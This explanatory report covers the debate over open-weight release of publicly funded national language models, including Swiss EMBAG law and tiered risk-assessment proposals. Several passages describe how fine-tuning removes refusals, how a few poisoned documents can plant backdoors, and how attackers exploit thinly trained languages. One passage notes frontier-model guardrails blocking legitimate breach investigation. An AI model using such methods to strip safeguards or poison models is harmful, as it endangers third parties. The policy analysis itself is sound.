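# Open-weight release requirements for publicly funded national language models

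## Publicly funded language models and what releasing their weights means

A national language model is a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) built with substantial public money or public computing time to serve a country or group of countries. Switzerland, Spain, Portugal, Sweden, Japan, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates each have at least one. Governments usually say they fund these models because they want one that handles the national language well and would rather not depend on a few foreign companies.

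The sums vary a lot. Portugal put 5.5 million euros from its Recovery and Resilience Plan into its model, Amália, according to INESC-ID's *AMALIA was officially launched and is now ready for open use*. Sanders and Schneier (2026) estimate in *Rewiring Democracy Now* that the computing alone for Switzerland's Apertus would have cost between $36 million and $100 million at commercial prices. Most of these teams publish the finished model for anyone to download. People disagree about whether they should keep doing so as the models get stronger, and the disagreement depends on what exactly a team gives away when it publishes a model.

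### What weights are

Releasing a language model's weights mostly means publishing a file of numbers. The model turns a piece of text into numbers, combines those with a very large set of stored numbers, called weights or parameters, and uses the result to calculate how likely each possible next fragment of text (a "token") is. The weights start as random values, and training adjusts them in tiny steps, over trillions of tokens, so that the predictions get better.

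The Barcelona Supercomputing Center develops Spain's ALIA and publishes its model card. The card, BSC-LT's *ALIA-40b-instruct-2606*, lists 40,433,885,184 parameters stored at two bytes each, so the whole model takes up about 81 gigabytes and fits on a cheap portable drive. The model was trained on 9.83 trillion tokens of text in 35 European languages.

Most of the money goes into training. Sanders and Schneier report that Apertus took about 6 million GPU hours (a GPU hour is one specialised chip working for one hour) for its final run, and perhaps 10 million including all the experiments. Downloading the weights costs almost nothing, so a state that publishes them gives recipients the result of all that computation, and they pay only to run the model.

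### What a holder of the weights can do

Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own hardware without asking the developer, who sees neither the questions nor the answers. That privacy is a large part of the appeal. *Apertus 1.5*, an announcement from EPFL, the Swiss federal university in Lausanne that co-develops Apertus, describes how the canton of Ticino uses the model to translate sensitive government documents in-house. Bajour, a news outlet in Basel, runs its own copy to prepare a daily newsletter.

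The hardware needed to run a model depends on its size. Abu Dhabi's Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, or MBZUAI (2026), designed the smallest model in its K2 Horizon family for watches and glasses. The recipe for the largest, given in the model card *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8* from the university's Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), calls for one server with eight high-end Nvidia chips. Such a server is expensive for a hobbyist but routine for a company or a government agency.

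A holder can also change the model. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a much smaller set of examples, and it can add abilities or remove refusals. ALIA's developers used it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. They trained the model on about 714,000 sample conversations, using 32 of the 4,480 GPUs in their part of the supercomputer, and then on about 70,000 pairs of better and worse answers, using 48. Roughly a quarter of those pairs taught the model to respond safely to dangerous requests. ALIA's refusals therefore come from a short late stage of training that changed the same weights everyone can download. A holder can run the same procedure with the opposite examples.

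Developers can also use released weights to make other models. The Portuguese team developed Amália from EuroLLM-9B, an earlier European model, as Portugal Global notes. National models rely on corporate open weights about as often as they provide an alternative to them. Singapore's SEA-LION began as a small model trained from scratch, but recent versions are largely fine-tuned copies of models from Google and Alibaba, according to Sanders and Schneier. The ALIA team used DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese company's downloadable model, to write the answers in more than 140,000 of its English training conversations.

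### API access, open weights and fully open release

The most restrictive common arrangement is access through an API (application programming interface). The weights stay on the developer's servers, and users send text to the model and receive text back. The developer can log or filter requests, change the model at any time, or end a customer's access. OpenAI and Anthropic work this way. They neither offer their models for download nor disclose the data and techniques behind them, according to *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026), a Reuters story in The Express Tribune.

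An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever the licence says about use. Once someone has downloaded a copy, none of the controls in the previous paragraph apply to it. The best-known examples are the Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi series from Chinese companies, which release the weights but generally publish much less about how they made the models.

A fully open model comes with its weights, its training code and its training data, or at least a precise account of the data. The argument for releasing all of this is mostly scientific. *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026), the paper on Japan's model of that name, argues that outsiders cannot work out from the final weights alone how a model acquired its abilities, biases and safety properties. The Apertus team also published intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training,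 so that researchers can observe abilities as they appear (EPFL, *Apertus*).

The phrase "or a precise account" matters because a team may have the right to train on a text without having the right to distribute copies. LLM-jp, the Japanese group, sorts its data into five levels. Only the most permissive level allows the group to redistribute the data, while the next two allow it to train public models on the data but not to redistribute it. The group's test is whether a third party could obtain the same material or construct an equivalent from public information.

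The move from API access to open weights matters most for misuse, because the weights are the only part of a release needed to run and fine-tune a model. Someone with all of Apertus's training data and code but not its weights would still need millions of GPU hours to train the model. Data and code matter more to auditors, people studying the model's history and rival labs.

A model can also be available through more than one of these arrangements. Swisscom, the Swiss telecommunications company, offers Apertus as a hosted service, and anyone can download the same model from Hugging Face, the main public website for sharing AI models.

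### Which models, and how open they are

Developers' labels need checking against what is available for download. MBZUAI announced K2 Horizon on 3 September 2026 as fully open, with weights, code, training data and methodology. But according to IFM's model card for the flagship, the final weights were out, while the data, training code and intermediate checkpoints "will be released". The delay may well have been a matter of uploading files, but at that point the flagship was open-weight rather than fully open.

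Falcon, from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute (TII), is a less clear case. In January 2026 the institute released Falcon-H1R 7B for download, under its own licence according to The Decoder, and TII's *Big leap for UAE's homegrown AI* (2026) presented this as open source. Its newest language model, Falcon-Emirati, came out in October. Al Bayan's *معهد الابتكار التكنولوجي يطلق "فالكون إماراتي" ونماذج ذكاء اصطناعي عربية* (2026) mentions one way to access it, the institute's own chat platform, so it is not clear that Falcon-Emirati is as open as the earlier model.

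AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI, describes the licence for Sweden's GPT-SW3 as open and permissive, whereas the European Open Source AI Index's *GPT-SW3* entry records a custom agreement. The entry also records that the model card describes the data sources. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of European universities, research centres and companies, is still building its series of models. It defines "truly open" to include data, documentation, training and testing code and evaluation metrics, and its *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe* already links to the code. *AMALIA Technical Report* (Simplício, Vinagre and colleagues, 2026) describes Portugal's Amália as fully open source, and The Next Web's *Portugal open-sources Amália, its first national AI model* lists the model, datasets and source code as free to use.

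In the table, "B" stands for billions of parameters and "M" for millions. Apache 2.0 is a standard software licence that permits commercial use and modification.

| Model | Public backer | Size | Latest version | Degree of openness | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (computing time) and ETH Board | 8B and 70B at first release | Version 1.5, 2026 | Fully open, Apache 2.0 | EPFL |
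| ALIA | Spanish government, with EU recovery funds | 40B | June 2026 | Weights and fine-tuning data, Apache 2.0 | BSC-LT |
| Amália | Portugal's Recovery and Resilience Plan | 9B | July 2026 | Fully open | Portugal Global |
| GPT-SW3 | Vinnova, Sweden's innovation agency | 126M to 40B | November 2023 | Open weights, custom licence | AI Sweden |
| OpenEuroLLM | European Union | Series in progress | In progress, 2026 | Fully open by design; code public | OpenEuroLLM |
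| Falcon | Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council | Up to 34B among 2026 models | October 2026 (Falcon-Emirati, 7B) | Open weights for H1R 7B, own licence; chat access for Falcon-Emirati | TII |
| K2 Horizon | MBZUAI, Abu Dhabi | 0.9B to 375B | September 2026 | Open weights, Apache 2.0; flagship's card promises data and code | MBZUAI |
| LLM-jp-4 | National Institute of Informatics, Japan | 8B and 32B | 2026 | Fully open, Apache 2.0 | Liu and colleagues |

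South Korea's state-backed models A.X K1 and K-EXAONE are part of the same movement, but large companies build them. SK Telecom builds A.X K1, and LG AI Research builds K-EXAONE.

### Where the openness comes from

The table lists who funded each model and what was released, but not why. The weights could have been released for three quite different reasons.

A law can require public bodies, or anyone who takes public money, to publish what they make, including model weights. Neither the developer nor the ministry can then withhold the weights unless the legislature changes the law.

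A grant or computing award may require the recipient to release the model's weights. This condition binds one recipient for one project, and the funder can waive it or leave it out of the next call for proposals.

Or the developer may simply have chosen it, in which case the developer can choose differently next time.

People who call national models "mandated open" rarely say which of these three they mean. Strictly, only a law or an award condition is a release requirement. Developers who explain their releases mostly describe them as a choice. Eric Xing, who founded the institute behind K2 Horizon, described the release to MBZUAI as what a "conviction looks like when an institution commits to it completely". A chief researcher at TII attributed the open release of Falcon-H1R to the institute's commitment to accessibility and collaboration. The ALIA card cites "the benefit of society".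 These statements are not evidence of an obligation, but they don't rule out a binding clause, and European grants in particular may contain one.

A voluntary commitment to openness can still be strict. The LLM-jp group refuses to train on data that OpenAI's, Anthropic's or Meta's models helped to produce, because those companies' terms conflict, or might conflict, with its release policy. This ruled out FineWeb-Edu, a popular dataset whose makers had used Meta's Llama to help select educational web pages. Liu and colleagues describe redoing the selection with a model under an acceptable licence and running it over 24.5 billion documents, which took 128 GPUs about a day and a half. That effort shows the group is serious about openness, though the policy itself doesn't oblige it to continue.

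Apertus is harder to classify because the stated goals of its computing grants are equally compatible with publishing the weights and with keeping them on a server in Lugano. Those goals included developing "trustworthy AI" and protecting Switzerland's "digital sovereignty". Sanders and Schneier add that the scientists deliberately kept decisions about the project away from political institutions.

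Public funding also does not seem to determine when a model is openly released. The European Open Source AI Index dates GPT-SW3 to December 2022, but *Open release of GPT-SW3* (Sahlgren, 2023) announced the release on 16 November 2023. If the Index's date is right, Sweden had a publicly funded model for most of a year before releasing it openly.

### Hazardous capability, and why the policy is in question

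Hazardous capability is the ability to give substantial help with serious harm, chiefly large cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. The definition depends heavily on what counts as substantial. A model that finds an unknown flaw in widely used software and writes a working attack on it clearly qualifies, while one that paraphrases a chemistry textbook gives almost no help. Many cases between these two are open to dispute.

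A model may also be capable of harmful tasks that it refuses to do. ALIA's developers had other language models generate about 18,000 prompts for safety training from examples written by human annotators. The largest category, indiscriminate weapons, had 2,838 prompts. When the developers attacked the finished model with hostile prompts, 4.5% of attempts succeeded on average. Both numbers concern what the model will say as released. For an open-weight model, what it could do after someone fine-tunes the refusals away matters more, and a low attack success rate does not measure that.

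Open release became the habit when national models had modest abilities. Sanders and Schneier compared the first Apertus's results on standard tests to those of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT of 2022, and ALIA's developers still say it cannot carry out multi-step tasks on its own. K2 Horizon appears more capable. IFM reports that its flagship model scores 70.2% on a test of work through a computer's command line, against 80.9% for the best closed model in its comparison, which omits the strongest closed models. If a later model in such a series turns out to be dangerous, nobody can recall the copies already downloaded.

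There are three positions on releasing the weights of publicly funded language models. The first is that the public paid for the weights and is therefore owed them. The second is that each model should be tested before release, and people's access should depend on the measured risk. The third and most restrictive is that ordinary national models can be released openly, but the strongest should stay closed, with the state or the developer running them for approved users.

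## The case that the public should receive the weights it paid for

The argument for publishing national models is older than the models. In September 2017 the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), a charity that promotes software anyone may use, study, share and improve, launched the campaign "Public Money? Public Code!" It called for laws requiring software developed for the public sector with public money to be released under a free licence. Matthias Kirschner, the charity's president, said at the launch, "If it is public money, it should be public code as well!" FSFE's *Public Money?* (2017), the launch announcement, lists 31 founding signatories, including the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association. Five days later Creative Commons (2017) reported nearly 40 organisations and more than 6,200 individuals, and FSFE has since collected signatures from 238 organisations and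 39,156 people.

### From code to weights

The argument that the public should receive the weights it paid for rests on four premises. The first is that taxpayers funded the model. This is not enough on its own, because taxpayers also fund fighter jets without being entitled to receive one.

The second premise is that copying costs nothing, which makes software different. Giving a program to one more person takes nothing away from the people who already have it, so there is no obvious reason to refuse.

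Third, reuse avoids paying twice. FSFE lists tax savings among its reasons, because authorities would no longer have to program similar applications from scratch. Schlauri and Stürmer (2021), writing for the Swiss open-source association CH Open, argued that Switzerland's federal, cantonal and local governments could avoid a considerable part of the billions they spend on IT every year.

The fourth premise is that inspection builds trust. If outsiders can read the code, they can look for flaws and check that the program does what the authority claims.

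The first three premises carry over to model weights fairly well. Taxpayers paid for Apertus just as they paid for any tax-filing program, and a copy of ALIA fits on a portable drive. The reuse premise may even be stronger for weights than for code. Portugal's team built on EuroLLM-9B and so avoided paying again for the most expensive step.

The second premise is incomplete, though, because an extra copy has to be harmless as well as free. A public download is available to everyone in the world, whether or not they paid any tax. People don't worry about this with tax-filing software, but they would with a model that had hazardous capabilities.

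University researchers build many national models, which also makes these models different from the software FSFE had in mind. The parallel tradition in research, open access, holds that the public should be able to read the science it funds. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, argued that exactly the same rationale applies to publicly funded code, and Creative Commons drew the same link to research and teaching materials. A publicly funded model arguably falls under both traditions, as software and as a research result.

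Governments have already applied the slogan "Public Money, Public Code" to AI. Germany's digital ministry used it when releasing a set of AI tools for speeding up planning procedures, according to heise online's *Public Money, Public Code*. Switzerland, where the principle is law, is the more instructive case.

### What Swiss law requires

The Swiss parliament's 2023 *Bundesgesetz über den Einsatz elektronischer Mittel zur Erfüllung von Behördenaufgaben* (EMBAG), a federal act on the use of electronic means to carry out official tasks, took effect on 1 January 2024. Article 9 requires federal authorities to disclose the source code of software that they develop, or pay others to develop, to carry out their tasks. Anyone may use, modify and share the software, and the authority may not charge a licence fee.

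Article 9 lets an authority withhold code if releasing it would infringe third parties' rights, such as a supplier's copyright in a component, or if there are "security-relevant reasons". The Federal Chancellery's *Application of OSS Article 9 EMOTA* (EMOTA is the act's English abbreviation) explains that the duty also doesn't apply to standard software that an authority buys without customising it.

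Rika Koch of the Bern University of Applied Sciences described the act as a paradigm change when presenting it to software developers (Koch, in *New Swiss Open Source Law*). Does the act oblige anyone to publish Apertus?

ETH Zurich and EPFL, which develop the model, seem to come under the act. The Bundesversammlung's *ETH-Gesetz* (1991), the law on the federal institutes of technology, puts the Confederation in charge of running them. That makes them look like "decentralised units" of the federal administration, which are public bodies with considerable independence. EMBAG has applied to such units since 1 May 2025. The government wanted the power to add them one at a time, but Parliament chose to cover them all unless the government exempts them. According to datenrecht.ch, a Swiss data-law site, only three bodies have a named exemption: the telecommunications surveillance service, the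 nuclear safety inspectorate and the fund for decommissioning nuclear plants.

Article 3 of the Bundesrat's *Verordnung über die digitalen Dienste und die digitale Transformation in der Bundesverwaltung* (2025), the government's ordinance on digital services, also exempts a decentralised unit's software from Article 9 if the unit developed it without federal money or in the course of research. The Bundeskanzlei's *Erläuternder Bericht zur Digitalisierungsverordnung* (2025), the Federal Chancellery's commentary on the ordinance, justifies the research exemption by the freedom of research and adds that each unit decides for itself whether it qualifies. Apertus had public funding, so its developers probably cannot use the first exemption, but the research exemption fits them very well.

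Article 10 of the act requires federal bodies to publish many of the datasets they generate, which might cover weights if they count as data, but the ordinance exempts research data from that duty too. So although EMBAG embodies "public money, public code", it almost certainly lets the developers of Apertus, the country's best-known publicly funded model, decide whether to release it.

The research exemption covers only decentralised units, so an ordinary federal office that trained a model for its own work would have to ask whether "source code of software" includes weights. Weights are produced by training rather than written by a programmer, and the act does not mention them. The Bundeskanzlei's *Häufig gestellte Fragen zur Veröffentlichung von OSS* (2025), a non-binding set of questions and answers for federal offices, comes closest to an answer. It classes an office's self-trained AI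 models as software and gives the algorithm, the training procedure and the code as examples of what that includes. Weights are not among the examples, though the list is open-ended.

The guidance also says that offices must publish models trained on open data, and that they may withhold a model, with reasons, if its training data included sensitive personal data or classified information. It leaves unclear whether they must publish a model trained on ordinary web pages, which are mostly neither open data nor classified. The federal cybersecurity office, BACS (2025), takes Article 9 to cover "algorithms and models" that it makes itself but not pure collections of data. A weights file could fit either category. The better reading is probably that weights are covered, because a "model" without them is only a set of instructions that takes millions of GPU hours to carry out. Still, an office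 that published its training code but kept the weights would have an arguable case.

Enforcement is also light. According to the Bundeskanzlei, no central body rules on exceptions, and refusing to publish has no direct consequence. An outsider who wants the code has to file a freedom-of-information request with the office that refused. When the reason for an exception disappears, the office must release the code, but the office itself has to notice the change. BACS requires a security sign-off before each of its own publications and allows itself a minimal release, or none, for security-critical components. In practice, Article 9 is a strong default, but the publishing authority can depart from it based on its own judgement of the security risk.

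Article 17, a lesser-known clause of the act, makes openness depend on the funding rather than on the authority. It lets the federal government give one-off grants to outside organisations for digital projects of high public interest, and anyone may freely use the results. This is closer to the original idea that whoever pays has a claim. However, the clause does not expressly require anyone to publish the results, and it applies only to projects that no other federal funding instrument supports.

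### Sovereignty, public AI and open science

If the law doesn't require the Swiss universities to publish the weights, there must be other reasons to do so. Governments most often cite sovereignty.

Supporters of open-weight release argue that a ministry that depends on a foreign company's API can lose the service overnight if the company retires the model or changes its terms, or if the company's own government tells it to stop. The last of these happened for a time in June 2026, when the United States restricted access to two Anthropic models. A model that the ministry has downloaded and runs in its own data centre would remain available. BACS makes a similar case for open source in general, arguing that it reduces dependence on individual suppliers and keeps know-how in the country.

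This is a good argument for a state to have the weights, but a weaker one for publishing them. A government that paid for a model can keep a copy on its own servers whether or not anyone else can download it, and no foreign supplier can take that copy away. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026), a review of security research written by four computer scientists at ETH Zurich, points out that a sovereign model can be open or closed, and classes South Korea's HyperCLOVA X THINK as fully closed.

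Supporters of open release reply that the state is not the only party that wants independence. The canton of Ticino and the newsroom of Bajour both run their own copies of Apertus, so neither has to worry about what the developers or the federal government will decide next year. If the funding stops or the team breaks up, a published model survives wherever people have saved it. Publication also gives countries with no model of their own something they could not have built, although a national treasury may not count that benefit to foreigners.

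Zingg and colleagues divide digital sovereignty into control over existing systems and the capacity to build new ones, or at least to obtain them without one-sided dependence. Open weights mostly help with control. A nation can inspect, adapt and run the model for as long as it has the hardware, but the model will become outdated, and a nation that cannot train a successor has to wait for someone else to release one. Published data and training code make training a successor somewhat easier, but they don't supply chips, energy or experienced engineers, and according to the review, obtaining a model is often the easiest part.

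Advocates of public AI have a different worry, that a handful of companies will control a technology everyone needs. They want governments to provide AI as they provide roads or libraries, with decisions about it open to public scrutiny. Open weights help because any firm or public body can host the model and sell access to it. Zingg and colleagues expect this competition to lower prices, since only the developer and its chosen partners can host a closed model. A university or broadcaster can also fine-tune the model for a dialect or minority language that no company considers worth the trouble. The review also cautions that the cost of computing still prevents small players from training their own models.

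The open-science argument goes beyond studying how one model came to behave as it does. According to the review, much of what people know about the vulnerabilities of language models came from research on open-weight models, which researchers then applied to closed ones. That research benefits even people who never use a national model. It does not always require a new release, because many corporate open-weight models are already available to study, but fully open national models add the training data and the history.

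### Where the comparison with software breaks down

The inspection premise weakens most when applied to weights instead of code. Advocates of open models often borrow the open-source programmers' saying that with enough reviewers, all bugs are shallow. Zingg and colleagues test this claim against four adversaries, each with a counterpart in ordinary software.

| Adversary | What the adversary does | Software counterpart |
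|---|---|---|
| Inference-time adversary | Uses prompts to get harmful answers, or hides instructions in text that the model will read | Malicious user |
| External model poisoner | Plants bad text where developers collect training data, or passes off a doctored copy of the model as the original | Supply-chain attacker |
| Malicious insider | Tampers with data, code or weights from inside an honest organisation | Malicious insider |
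| Malicious developer | Releases a model that works against its users | Malicious vendor |

In software, publishing source code can help against all four. This approach works much less well for language models, and the first difficulty is verification.

A user who doesn't trust the developer of open-source software can rebuild the program from the published code and compare the result with the distributed version, bit by bit. The equivalent for a language model would be to repeat the training, which hardly anyone can afford. Even then, two runs with the same data and code produce different weights, so a mismatch wouldn't prove that the published weights came from something else. Someone could therefore publish unobjectionable data and code alongside weights that were produced differently, and outsiders would have no practical way to tell.

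Reading the published data doesn't help much either. A few poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular phrase, and there are far too many documents to check closely enough. Even if someone found the poisoned documents, the developer could plausibly say they were already on the web when it collected the text.

Methods for proving how a model was trained are in development. A verifiable form of training has worked for a model with one billion parameters, but not for anything near the frontier. Another approach, attested training, runs training inside protected hardware that signs a record of which code and data went in and which weights came out. Users then have to trust the chip manufacturer instead of the developer. So far, attested training works only for small models and for fine-tuning. If it matures, it will strengthen the case for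 openness, because the public can check such a record only if they have the data, code and weights to compare it with.

Flaws in a model are also harder to patch than flaws in ordinary software. Developers can usually fix a program by changing a few lines of code and sending out an update, but a model's flaws aren't confined to an identifiable place. Developers can try further fine-tuning, or "unlearning" methods meant to remove specific knowledge, but these are unreliable and sometimes make the flaw harder to detect. Retraining from scratch is more dependable, but even that can't guarantee safe outputs. There is also no established channel for sending a fix to people who run the model offline, and some have modified their copies so heavily that an update would break them.

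Most software flaws endanger the person running the program, who therefore has a reason to install the patch. A model that helps someone build a weapon endangers other people. The person misusing it has every reason to keep the old version, so the danger remains however many honest users upgrade. This is probably the most important difference in the review between models and other software, because it undermines a mechanism that makes open-source software safer over time. The review concludes that developers must check a model before release on the assumption that adversaries will tamper with it.

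Openness also directly helps attackers. With the weights, they can design more effective attacks, some of which also work on other models, and cheaply fine-tune the refusals away. They can use published training data to see which languages the safety training covered thinly, and prior studies found that harmful requests succeed more often in such languages. This should particularly concern the makers of national models, which are often built solely to serve smaller languages.

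These objections weaken the case for release less than the review's title suggests, because the review compares open models with open-source software, whereas a government deciding about a national model is usually comparing open release with a closed API. API users have to take even more on trust, since they can't be sure that the model answering today is the one that passed last month's tests. People who run a downloaded copy at least know that they are using the model they tested, and if the training data is public, they can check whether the developer trained on the test questions. A closed developer could give an auditor private access, but the auditor would have the same trouble connecting the weights to the data, and nobody else could repeat the check.

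Zingg and colleagues accept a fair part of this argument. They grant that nobody can take an open-weight model away from a user with enough computing power, and that access to a model's internals makes research possible. They do not recommend any one level of openness. For people who want to host and adapt a model themselves, they give an example that favours publishing the weights and perhaps keeping the data and training code private, because releasing the data invites lawsuits and releasing the code may help attackers. They also acknowledge that nobody has yet measured how much risk each component adds, so their judgement that the balance favours attackers is reasoned from other people's experiments and could change.

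Supporters of open release have a narrower argument than the 2017 campaign had, because people can check a government's tax software for themselves but mostly can't check its language model. They can still argue that the public should get the weights because it paid for them and can reuse them, and because nobody can revoke them after release.

### A free copy that few people can run

People who have nothing against openness may still object that most citizens cannot do anything with a file of weights. At two bytes per parameter, the smaller version of Apertus takes up about 16 gigabytes and the larger one about 140. A good laptop can run the smaller version, especially if it is compressed at some loss of precision. The larger one needs specialised hardware, as does K2 Horizon's flagship. Publishing the weights and funding nothing else therefore gives the public a right that mainly companies,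 universities and government agencies are equipped to use.

EMBAG has the same gap. Article 9 rules out licence fees, but an authority that offers extra services such as integration, maintenance or support must normally charge enough to cover its costs.

Citizens don't need to run the model themselves if somebody hosts it for them, as Swisscom already does with Apertus. But a government could run the model on public servers and let every resident use it free of charge without ever releasing the weights. For someone who only wants a question answered in Romansh, the result would be the same or better. Zingg and colleagues similarly think a closed release may be the better choice for users with little technical expertise.

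A government that takes the taxpayer's claim seriously would probably have to pay to release the model and also to host it every year. The objection also gets stronger as national models improve, if better models keep being bigger, because fewer of the people who paid for them could run them at home. A well-funded company or a foreign state could still download such a model and use it the same day.

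## The case for releasing only after a risk assessment

Under the middle position, the public still has a claim to the weights, but that claim depends on what the finished model can do. A government that promises open release when it signs the grant commits itself before the model exists and can be tested.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue that demonstrated safety should determine how open a model is, rather than ideology, precedent or commercial pressure. *Beyond the Binary*, their paper for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, covers advanced open-weight models in general, but the argument applies regardless of who funded the model.

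### Levels of access, and the evidence for each

Özcan and colleagues describe three levels of access, though they don't number them or specify the evidence needed for each. Most models would stay open. If a model exceeds a risk threshold but has clear scientific value, credentialed researchers could apply to download the weights, much as medical researchers apply to UK Biobank for health data. Other people could use the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that never exposes the weights. If there is no safe way to release a model, it would stay unreleased. They accept that this could eventually leave most of the world without the strongest models.

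Evidence for the risk assessment would come from testing the model against specific threat scenarios. Some proponents recommend the "safety case", an approach from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), in which a developer states a precise safety claim, presents evidence, and explains how the evidence supports the claim. Government institutes like UK AISI would lead on thresholds and test methods, together with the EU AI Office and specialists in fields such as chemical weapons.

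The specialists matter because experts who agree on the facts can still disagree about urgency. The US National Academies and the RAND Corporation both concluded in 2025 that AI could not yet fully automate making a biological weapon. The Academies mostly studied specialised design tools and saw general language models as a possible future concern, while RAND studied the language models and warned that they were rapidly approaching expert level in biology.

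Developers now mostly assess their own models. Before publishing its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned it for malicious tasks and concluded that it was no more dangerous than existing models. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, find the method sensible but object that it had no outside oversight. DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models within weeks and presented no comparable tests.

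*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines the levels more sharply, as green, yellow and red zones. A model is green only if the risk would remain acceptable after someone maliciously fine-tuned it. The framework is a joint project of Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models and so has a stake in the rules.

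Supporters of assessment before release also argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because a closed model's developer can reduce some of the risk by controlling access. With open weights, one skilled team can remove the safeguards and upload the result for people without that skill to download. The assessor therefore has to consider what the most capable attacker could get the model to do.

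Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, express a similar idea as a formula. An assessor rates each system from 1 to 3 on capability (C), autonomy (A), the consequences of failure in its field (D), and its intended use and safety record (S). The highest rating decides the tier:

T = max{T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S}

A model built for schools would therefore be placed in Tier 3 if it were good enough at hacking. But offering a system for operational use in finance or critical infrastructure is also enough to put it in Tier 3, so, oddly, a weak national model could lose its public download because of who its customers are.

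| Proposal | Public download | Restricted access | No public weights | Assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Özcan and colleagues | Most models | Downloads for verified researchers; sandboxes | Models with no safe way to release them | Safety institutes, EU AI Office, specialists |
| Tse and colleagues | Green zone | Yellow zone: staged, vetted or gated release | Red zone: suspension until re-evaluation | Developer, with outside audit for the strongest models |
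| Toh and Jain | Tier 1 and some of Tier 2 | Upper Tier 2: registered users | Tier 3: vetted organisations, mostly through hosted access | Independent evaluation body |

### Opening the components separately

All three proposals are mainly about weights. In *Untangling AI Openness* (*Wisconsin Law Review*, 2026), Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma argue that this focus is too narrow. They divide an AI system into computing hardware, data, source code, weights, system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to the model), operational controls and records, applications, and the people who build it. Each component can be more or less open, and opening one may help one policy goal but harm another.

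They say public money can pay for anything from full release to controlled access, and they don't name a best point in between. A funding programme could make recipients share data, document their experiments openly or contribute to shared safety tools. A government buying AI could require open documentation and compatible interfaces even if the model stays proprietary. In their view, public funding doesn't automatically entitle the public to the weights, and the funder has to decide which components it wants opened.

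A funder with a hazardous model may have reason to hold back the weights, but that doesn't justify holding back everything else. The team could still publish its test results, its system prompt and an account of its data.

A publicly funded developer can't always publish its training recipe. Z.ai's August 2026 model card for *GLM-5.3* attributes every improvement over GLM-5.2, including a large increase in hacking ability, to post-training, the stage that follows the initial training on raw text. GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so anyone with the post-training data and code could have reproduced much of that increase without paying for the expensive first stage. In a case like this, the developer would have to withhold both the recipe and the weights.

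### A worked example: a national model that finds software flaws

Suppose a group of universities has built a national model with a public grant, and early tests suggest that it is very good at finding flaws in software. Z.ai faced a similar problem with GLM-5.3. On 14 August 2026 it announced that it would delay the model's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting such flaws, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported.

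The group should first choose a baseline and a threshold, before it sees results it might want to explain away. The natural baseline is the best model anyone can already download. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two recent open models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier, so the baseline is fairly high and rising.

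Next it tests the model in the form that would be released, and measures its ability to find flaws separately from its ability to exploit them. CyberGym measures how well a model finds known vulnerabilities. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets towards a working attack, using 41 vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine. GLM-5.3 scored below both American models on that test. A model that did well on CyberGym but badly on ExploitBench would be less worrying, since defenders mainly need to find flaws, while attackers also need to exploit them.

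Then the group, or preferably an outside auditor with full access to the weights, fine-tunes a copy of the model to remove its refusals and improve its attack capabilities, and runs the tests again. These results should decide whether to release the weights. If the group later changes the training data, the post-training, the model's tools or the form of release, Tse and colleagues say it should retest whatever the change affects.

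If the altered copy is no more useful to an attacker than models already available, the group releases everything. The public gets the weights on schedule and better evidence about them than it gets for most open models.

The group might delay release if the model has found many flaws that people could fix soon. Z.ai gave selected security partners access first, then published the weights under the permissive MIT licence. Its public ledger listed 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. With a delay, the public gets the same weights slightly later and, if maintainers use the time well, safer software too. Two weeks seems short for that many repairs. A delay also only helps with the flaws found so far, and the published model can go on finding new ones.

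Vetted access would suit a model whose attack skills will stay dangerous for longer. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic already require organisations to register before using their most capable models for security exploits. The group could add hosted fine-tuning, in which users train the model on their own data while the weights stay with the provider. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* recommends this as an intermediate stage; it comes from Thinking Machines, an American AI developer that sells such a service. A broadcaster could still adapt the national model to a dialect, but it would no longer have a private copy that nobody can withdraw.

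Most of the public would benefit only indirectly, through more secure software, and some defenders would lose out. Axios reports that when Hugging Face investigated a breach in 2026, it used the downloadable GLM-5.2 because guardrails on American frontier models had blocked its requests.

If even vetted access looks too dangerous, the group releases no version of the model. The public gets the documentation and perhaps an earlier checkpoint that passes the same tests. That is a poor return on the grant, but the decision need not be final. Thinking Machines point out that a model held back today may become safe enough to release as defences improve.

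### Objections

The obvious weakness is that nobody knows where to set the threshold. Tse and colleagues ask assessors to weigh the model's capability, its likely users, the setting and society's resilience in one overall judgement, so two competent assessors could easily disagree. Toh and Jain limit how widely a model can be accessed, using a function that falls as capability rises, but they give no values for it. Thinking Machines acknowledge they haven't settled what evidence should move a model to the next stage or what should stop it.

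Supporters can reply that a comparison is easier to apply than an absolute limit, because an assessor can check whether the altered model beats the best downloadable one by a margin agreed in advance. But each new release raises the baseline for the next, and small increases in risk add up.

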